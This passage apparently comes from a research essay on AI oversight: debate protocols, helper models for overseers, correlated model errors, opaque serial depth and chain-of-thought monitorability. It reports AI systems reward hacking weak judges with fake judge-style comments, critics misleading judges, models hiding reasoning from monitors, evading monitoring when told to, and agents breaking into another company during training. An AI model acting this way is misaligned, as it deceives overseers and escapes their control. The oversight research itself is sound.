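Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would fool a judge, because the dishonest argument looks so unlike the honest one. Their physics examples worried them more. They thought they could build a misleading argument that looked like an honest one for every question they had studied. In the honest arguments, a judge often had to be at least 99% sure about a single claim to side with the right debater. This evidence comes from the team's own examples, though. A reader who asked whether other experts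 could find the flaws was told that nobody had tested this systematically.

The reader also suggested that the honest debater could start a debate about whether the argument is of this suspicious kind. But an expert may distrust an argument only because she has solved many similar problems and this approach feels wrong. She can't easily turn that feeling into steps a layperson can check.

Debate still works for short arguments and for arguments that fail only if many steps are wrong. For example, a conclusion might have 1,000 supporting claims and fail only if at least 100 of them are false. If it does fail, a judge who checks 30 claims at random has about a 96% chance of finding a false one.

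### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a form of debate in which the critic doesn't have to find the flaw. One AI, the prover, breaks a claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only says how likely they are to be true. A debate runs as follows:

1. The prover says whether the main claim is true, and the estimator gives a probability that it is. The prover gets a small initial reward, which is larger on average the more the estimator agrees with it.
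2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for each combination of true and false subclaims. Together these imply a new probability for the claim itself.
4. If the new probability differs from the old one, the prover gains in proportion to the difference if it named the right direction, and loses if it named the wrong one. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.
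5. The prover picks one subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat. In the last round, a human verdict takes the place of the estimator's new probability.

Suppose the prover defends the argument with one false step among 1,024. The estimator gives the whole argument a probability of 0 of being correct. The prover splits it in half, and the estimator answers that exactly one half is wrong, with each half equally likely to be the wrong one. This still implies a probability of 0 for the whole, so the prover gains nothing. Each half now has a 50% probability of being correct, each quarter will have 75%, and after ten rounds a single step will have 1,023/1,024.

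A person then judges that step. If the prover said "too low", it gains 1/1,024 when the step is correct and loses 1,023/1,024 when the step is false, which happens one time in 1,024. The prover's average gain from its long argument is therefore zero, even though nobody located the flaw.

An honest prover faces the opposite danger, because an estimator could use the same tactic to cast doubt on a correct argument by giving every subclaim a slightly low probability. The proof therefore needs an assumption about how much small errors in the subclaims can matter. Let *z* be the true answers to the subclaims, and let *M*(*z*) be the answer they imply for the main claim. The breakdown is *ρ*-stable if, whenever each answer in *z*′ has at most a chance *ε* of differing from the true one,

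P(*M*(*z*′) ≠ *M*(*z*)) ≤ *ρε*.

In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' example, two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that a majority do. With 300 studies, 200 are favourable, and 50 of those would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so *ρ* is 4. If each study has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 4% chance of being wrong, even if the errors are related. But a chain of 300 steps that must all be right could be wrong every time, even with the same 1% chance of error per step.

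The main theorem has two parts. If an honest prover can find a stable breakdown and answer every subclaim in it, its expected reward is at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1) against any estimator, where *d* is the number of levels of splitting. And for any prover, honest or not, there is an estimator that holds its average reward to at most

P(the prover's answer is correct)/*ρ*^(*d*+1) + *η*.

The term *η* can be made arbitrarily small by allowing the estimator more computation. A prover that often gives wrong answers therefore receives a lower reward than one that answers correctly. This second part doesn't require stability. When only unstable breakdowns exist, the judge may reject correct answers, but a prover still can't gain by being dishonest.

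This guarantee helps little with strictly serial reasoning. If a chain needs every step and the prover splits it in half each time, *ρ* is 2, because an error in either half makes the whole chain fail. With 1,024 steps and ten levels, the guaranteed reward is only 1/2,048. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that the number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows as *ρ*ᵈ, which here is 1,024, the same as the number of steps. The protocol saves work only when *ρ* is much smaller than the number of subclaims at each split, as it can be with a large body of evidence. They suggest that debaters could write mathematical claims as Lean proofs and use this protocol for less precise claims.

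The theorem falls short of a working system in other ways. The proof builds the estimator using the true answers to the subclaims, which nobody has, so it shows that a good estimator exists but not that training would find it. The bound on the estimator's size includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims per split, which is 64 for two subclaims and over a billion for ten. The result holds on average over many questions and doesn't guarantee the right verdict on any one of them. The definition of stability in an earlier preprint caused an error in the main theorem, which the July 2026 version corrects.

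### Experiments with models as debaters and judges

Early work on training AIs to debate found no significant gain in judges' accuracy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first success.

The largest recent test is Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), which trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style maths problems. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and reward hacking means getting a high reward without doing the task well. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether each final answer was correct, and its verdicts were the only training signal. In the debate version, the trained model also played a critic that argued against each solution. The judge voted eight times on each exchange, and if six votes favoured the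 solution, the solver got a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

Without a critic, accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell while the reward kept rising. The solver had learned to insert comments made to look like the judge's remarks, and 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level. Training on the known answers reached 77.3%, so adding a critic closed about 45% of the gap. The gain of two percentage points is small, but the stability matters more when nobody knows the right answers, because developers then can't tell when to stop training.

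The critic also learned to mislead the judge. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, so the researchers capped critiques at 50 to 150 words. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues as hard as possible whatever the facts, since developers keep only the solver's first answer after training. They concede that the critic fell short of this ideal by using capital letters and claiming catastrophic flaws, and that a word limit may stop it from explaining a subtle error.

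Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before it answered and limiting it to fewer than 50 words. Its verdicts were then most reliable when the solver could reply to the critic in a further round of debate, and least reliable when there was no critic. The researchers found no benefit from the reply in early tests with the normal judge.

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate without training the debaters. A strong model solved a problem, a second copy chose whether to agree with the solution and gave its reasons, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was correct. The paper compared this setup with consultancy, in which only the solver speaks. Debate clearly improved on consultancy in five of eight combinations of models and tasks. The table shows those five, with scores out of 1 that weigh correct and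 incorrect solutions equally.

| Task | Debater and judge | Solution only | Solver adds explanations | Solution and critic's opening | Critic and rebuttals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
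| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.83 |

The fourth row is weaker evidence than it looks, because the judge did just as well with the solution alone as with debate. Debate beat consultancy there only because the solver's extra explanations misled the judge.

Rebuttals made almost no difference in any row, which casts doubt on the idea of narrowing a dispute round by round. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and that the judge often followed the critic. For the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong.

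A debate researcher objected in the comments that a critic free to agree is part of an elaborate grading system, and that a test of oversight needs an opponent who is trying to win. He also suspected that the scoring favoured debate. Elasky and colleagues accepted the first objection. In response to the concern about scoring, they recalculated the results with a measure that gives random guessing a score of zero, and the five improvements remained.

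The evidence is mixed on whether adding rounds and training the critic help. *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* imitates training by generating several attempts and keeping the one that scores best with the judge. Adding rounds made the judge harder to fool, but optimising both the solver and the critic was no better, within the margin of error, than optimising the solver against a fixed critic. Kenton and colleagues found that fixed critics didn't help and concluded that the critic has to learn alongside the solver. Real training can teach a solver tricks that it would almost never produce in a handful of attempts, which might explain the difference.

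None of these experiments tested whether debate can lead a judge to one step of a long chain, because every judge read the whole solution. Kenton and colleagues also had their judge rule on the final answer rather than the reasoning. They point out that a judge shown a real flaw may still have to solve the problem, since the answer could be right anyway, which reduces the advantage of finding a local error.

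Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, came closer by training small Llama models in a version of prover-estimator debate about long reading passages. A stronger model judged the last subclaim in each debate. Neither side clearly improved. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and in a sample debate its probabilities stayed near 50% even though it had access to the passage. The prover's subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support.

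Guan and Hou argue that incentives that work in theory may not be learnable in practice, but they don't think their results refute the protocol. Their models had 1 to 8 billion parameters, and the largest trained for only 120 rounds. They also trained the estimator directly on the stronger model's verdicts, whereas in the original protocol the estimator loses what the prover gains. Their debates were shallow and contained no deliberately hidden flaws, so the protocol's answer to obfuscated arguments remains untested.

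## Whether helpers can be added without much added risk

A helper can leave an overseer worse off even if it catches most faults. Suppose she catches 30% of an agent's harmful actions without help and 80% with it, so the share she misses falls from 70% to 20%. If the helper also makes her confident enough to let the agent attempt four times as many risky actions, more harm gets through than before.

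Finnveden's guess that developers could train AIs to help "without adding too much extra risk" therefore depends partly on how people use them. It also rests on four assumptions about the helpers and the text they read:

1. Finding the context for a step is easier than doing the reasoning, so a weaker model that people have more reason to trust can do it.
2. The helper and the reasoner make different mistakes.
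3. The written chain contains the reasoning that matters.
4. Using the helper's verdicts doesn't make the chain less informative.

### Finding context and understanding it

Some context is easy to find. In the database example, a helper has to search actions 56 to 289 for anything that touched the new backup, which doesn't require knowing how to run a database. The search also takes little computation if the helper is small, because a model's computation per token grows with its size. A helper with a tenth of the reasoner's parameters can read the whole log with about a tenth of the computation used to write it.

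Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computation it monitors. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the actions, the available reasoning and the full sequence of events. The small overhead is encouraging, but presumably only the classifiers check most of the activity. The investigators also look for conduct such as data theft and unauthorized access, which is simpler than judging whether step 612 of a proof follows from the earlier steps.

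Finding context becomes much harder when no single step states what the overseer needs. Suppose an agent notes at step 20 that the hose's timer runs on UTC, at step 150 that local time is an hour ahead, and at step 400 that the timer shuts the hose off at 8:20. At step 700 it concludes that the tank will be empty at 9:40. The overseer needs to know that the hose stops at 9:20 local time, but the agent never wrote that down. A helper that searches for the hose's shut-off time will find 8:20 and may report it without converting it to local time. To give her the right time, the helper has to combine all three remarks, which the agent failed to do.

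In a difficult proof, this can be most of the work. To explain why "the second case" is impossible, a helper may have to follow two hundred steps and recognise which of them matter. Some harms are even harder to spot because nothing in the chain refers to them. An agent that drains the tank may never have considered that a greenhouse depends on the water. The helper would then have to predict the plan's consequences on its own, or someone would have to think to ask it about the greenhouse.

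A developer can ease the problem by having the reasoner propose the relevant steps and the weaker helper confirm them. Confirming that steps 20, 150 and 400 give a shut-off time of 9:20 is easier than finding those steps. But the reasoner may leave out steps that count against it, so the helper still has to search for those. The more understanding this search takes, the stronger the helper must be. If the helper is as strong as the reasoner and was trained in much the same way, the overseer has little reason to trust it more than the reasoner.

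### Mistakes that two models share

A second model is most useful when its mistakes have nothing to do with the first model's. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far this is from being true. Two accurate models agree often just because both are usually right, so they subtracted the agreement expected by chance:

*κ* = (*c*_obs − *c*_exp)/(1 − *c*_exp).

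Here *c*_obs is how often the models agree and *c*_exp is how often two models with the same accuracies would agree if their errors were unrelated. A *κ* of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. CAPA, their version of the measure, also accounts for the probability each model gives to each answer and treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

Researchers compared the mistakes of 130 models with those of similarly accurate models from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions increased the similarity only slightly, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. This weakens the suggestion that a client can get independent opinions by using AIs from rival companies.

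The overseer catches fewer errors when a helper tends to make the same mistakes as the reasoner. Suppose a reasoner answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 100 wrong. A helper that is also 90% accurate answers the same questions, and the overseer investigates whenever they disagree. By chance, the two would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the questions. If they actually agree on 91%, *κ* is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5. The helper then repeats 55 of the reasoner's 100 errors, and the overseer misses them. If their mistakes were unrelated, the helper would repeat only 10.

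Adding helpers doesn't fix this if some questions mislead every model. The table assumes that such questions exist, that the models' errors on all other questions are unrelated, and that every model is 90% accurate. The values of *κ* are illustrative.

| *κ* | Errors left after one helper, out of 100 | Errors left after two helpers | Errors left after any number of further helpers |
|---|---|---|---|
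| 0 | 10 | 1 | nearly 0 |
| 0.25 | 33 | 27 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 53 | 53 |
| 0.75 | 78 | 77 | 77 |

Rahman and colleagues' step labels fit this pattern, since a majority vote of 16 checks by one model was right far less often than it would have been if the checks' errors were unrelated.

Goel and colleagues also found that models acting as judges gave higher marks to models like themselves. Nine judges marked written answers from a range of models without seeing the correct answers. The correlation between a judge's marks and its similarity to the model it marked averaged 0.84. Part of this is because accurate models tend to resemble each other, but the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after the researchers controlled for accuracy. In one case, Qwen2.5-72B passed 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although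 the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%).

A model can also learn less from another model that is similar to it. When the researchers trained stronger models on labels from weaker ones, the stronger models improved most on tasks where they and the weaker models had made different mistakes.

This evidence is limited because the similarity scores come from multiple-choice questions, not from steps in a chain, and the models are about two years old. The main comparison was between models of similar accuracy, so it doesn't measure the overlap between a strong reasoner and a much weaker helper.

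An overseer can reduce the overlap by asking the helper a different question from the one the reasoner answered. If both models get the same theorem wrong, asking the helper whether the proof is correct may not expose the error. But the helper can still correctly flag that step 612 uses a theorem that no earlier step proves, and the overseer can look up the theorem. The overseer can also use programs that redo arithmetic or replay tool calls, which don't share the models' training.

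None of this covers a helper that misleads the overseer on purpose. If the helper is a copy of the reasoner, whatever led the reasoner to hide a fault may also lead the helper not to report it. This is another reason to prefer a weaker model as the helper.

### Reasoning that the model doesn't write down

A helper that reads the chain can supply only what the model wrote. Long reasoning should mostly appear there, because a standard transformer can carry a result from its last layer back to its first only by writing a token. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, turn this into a measure of how much step-by-step computation a system can do between one readable point and the next. They calculate it as follows:

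1. Describe the system's whole computation as a circuit in which each gate performs one simple operation on one or two numbers.
2. Mark the points that people can read, such as the question and each token of the chain.
3. Find the longest path through the circuit that meets no marked point on the way.

The length of that path measures only serial work. Adding four numbers takes two levels, because a circuit can add two pairs at the same time and then add the results. Adding 1,024 numbers takes ten levels. Strictly, opaque serial depth is the depth of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that gives the same results. Finding that circuit is usually impractical, so Brown-Cohen and his co-authors calculate upper limits on its depth.

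For the smallest of the four Google Gemma 3 models analysed, the limit is 4,370 + 8 log₂ *T*, where *T* is the length of the text in tokens. This comes to 4,490 at the model's maximum length, and doubling the text adds only 8. The limit for the largest model is 11,662. If the smallest model passed its internal state straight back to itself 1,000 times without writing anything readable, its limit would rise to about 4.5 million. If it also kept an unreadable memory from one task to the next, its size and the length of its text would no longer set any limit.

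The result depends on which points count as readable, and Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a rule for deciding. They worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and Finnveden is one of them. Under their rule, a model's text counts as readable if three conditions hold. The model first learned to produce such text by imitating human-made material, its developers haven't added a new kind of output to it, and they haven't trained the model to use the text as a code for something else, such as its internal states. For a standard transformer, the resulting depth is roughly

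*L* × (4 log₂ *d* + log₂ *S* + 17),

where *L* is the number of layers, *d* is how many numbers represent each token inside the model and *S* is the length of the text. With 100 layers, a *d* of 8,192 and about 131,000 tokens, this gives 8,600. Doubling the layers doubles the depth, while doubling the text adds only 100.

A developer can calculate depth before training begins. Sheffield and colleagues found that no open-source model that reasons in text exceeds a depth of 17,000, and that depth has grown slowly in recent years. Because the calculation doesn't account for training, it counts text as readable even if training later makes it unintelligible. Sheffield and colleagues therefore recommend reporting depth alongside direct tests of how much a monitor can learn from the chain of thought.

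The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes recent tests in which models had to obey instructions about their chains of thought, for example to answer a genetics question without writing "chromosome". OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking obeyed in 0.3% of chains of 10,000 characters, and models generally had less control over longer chains. The results suggested that models would struggle to disguise their reasoning.

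Six months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model controlled its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. The accompanying model card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports "significantly lower full-context monitorability" at most output lengths.

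OpenAI found these problems mainly in tests that told Astra to evade monitoring, and it saw no sign of messages hidden in ordinary text. It infers that the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. It also found that Astra drew about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. That is good news, but if the flags depended partly on what the models wrote in their chains, some of the drop could be because Astra's chains revealed less.

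Nobody outside OpenAI knows why Astra's chain became less revealing. Press reports said Astra is a looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times for each token and so increases its depth. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues point out that this still allows a two- or threefold increase over OpenAI's other recent models, which may have been shallower than GPT-4. The safety experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

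A model with limited depth can still do some hidden reasoning. In *Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?*, Ashuach, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning absent from the written chain can determine the output of specially trained standard transformers, although the number of layers still limits the depth of that reasoning.

Hidden reasoning matters less to an overseer who only wants to know whether a proof is valid or a deletion is safe. The chain is also most likely to contain the important reasoning when the problem needs thousands of dependent steps, since a model can't do that many between one token and the next. This limit supports using helpers on the long chains that prompted Finnveden's caveat, but it offers much less protection against a simple bad choice, such as sending an email to the wrong person, which takes hardly any reasoning.

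### Verdicts that become rewards

A helper that reports only to an overseer doesn't change how the reasoner writes. But if a developer uses the helper's score as a training reward, the reasoner learns to write whatever scores well. Rewarding reasoning for looking free of problems can make it less informative about what the model is doing.

OpenAI has changed its advice on grading a model's reasoning. In 2023, it argued that rewarding each correct step would help keep reasoning readable. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines that the company published on 29 September 2026, under which automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that models don't learn to evade monitoring of it. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, and OpenAI expects to revise them. Sheffield and colleagues likewise advise developers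 to be cautious about training on a model's reasoning and to consider not doing it at all.

This seems to rule out much of what step verifiers were built for, but developers can separate a model's chain of thought from the argument it submits. A grader could score a finished proof step by step, or judge the case for a recommendation, without seeing the chain of thought. Finnveden hopes that overseers would reward arguments they recognise as good, and they can do that from the submitted argument alone. The helper can still read the chain of thought and report on it, as long as its report doesn't affect the reward.

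Keeping the report out of the reward doesn't remove all pressure, because developers act on what monitors find. Suppose half of a developer's training runs produce a model with a serious hidden fault, and a helper flags 90% of the faulty models and none of the sound ones. The developer discards each flagged model and trains another until one passes. The model that passes has a 9% chance of being faulty, or 47% if 90% of the runs produce the fault. In both cases, any faulty model that passes has a chain with nothing for the helper to flag. The developer would do better to find and correct whatever in the training caused the fault.

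Measuring how informative the chain is can show whether training is making it less so. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company evaluates this during training and again before deployment. Outsiders will check part of the process. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that four organisations signed agreements with OpenAI that month. One of them, Apollo Research, will assess whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, and whether the reasoning behind such subversion would be detectable. Apollo plans to publish two reports, though OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information. thezvi welcomes the arrangement but thinks it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

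### Testing a helper before relying on it

Helpers might add little risk because people can test them without understanding every chain they read. A developer can plant one fault in each of 300 chains and ask the helper to find them. The developer knows where each fault is, so nobody has to read the whole chain to check the helper's answer. If the helper finds all 300, its miss rate for faults of that kind is probably below 1%, by the same arithmetic as for 300 random checks of separate outputs.

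An overseer can also spot-check a helper's everyday briefings. Suppose each briefing makes 20 claims and cites a step for each one, and she looks up three at random. If four of the 20 are false, she has about a 51% chance of finding one in a single briefing and a 99.9% chance over ten briefings, so she will soon notice a careless helper. If only one claim in a briefing is false, her chance of finding it is 15%, so spot checks are a poor defence against a single decisive lie. They also can't reveal what a briefing left out, which is why she needs the planted faults as well.

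Developers can use real failures in the same way. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, and OpenAI expanded its monitoring afterward. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when OpenAI replayed the record of the incident, the expanded monitoring raised an alert more than 30 hours before the point where the break-in occurred. Because OpenAI already knew about the incident when it expanded the monitoring, the replay is better evidence about repeats of it than about new kinds of failure.

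These tests are informative only if the helper behaves the same way when it isn't being tested. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI asks developers in its September guidelines to track whether models recognise that they are being tested. A weaker helper is probably less able to tell a planted fault from a real one, so its test results may be a better guide to how it will behave in use. A developer who needs a stronger helper to follow a difficult chain can be less sure that its test results will hold in use.
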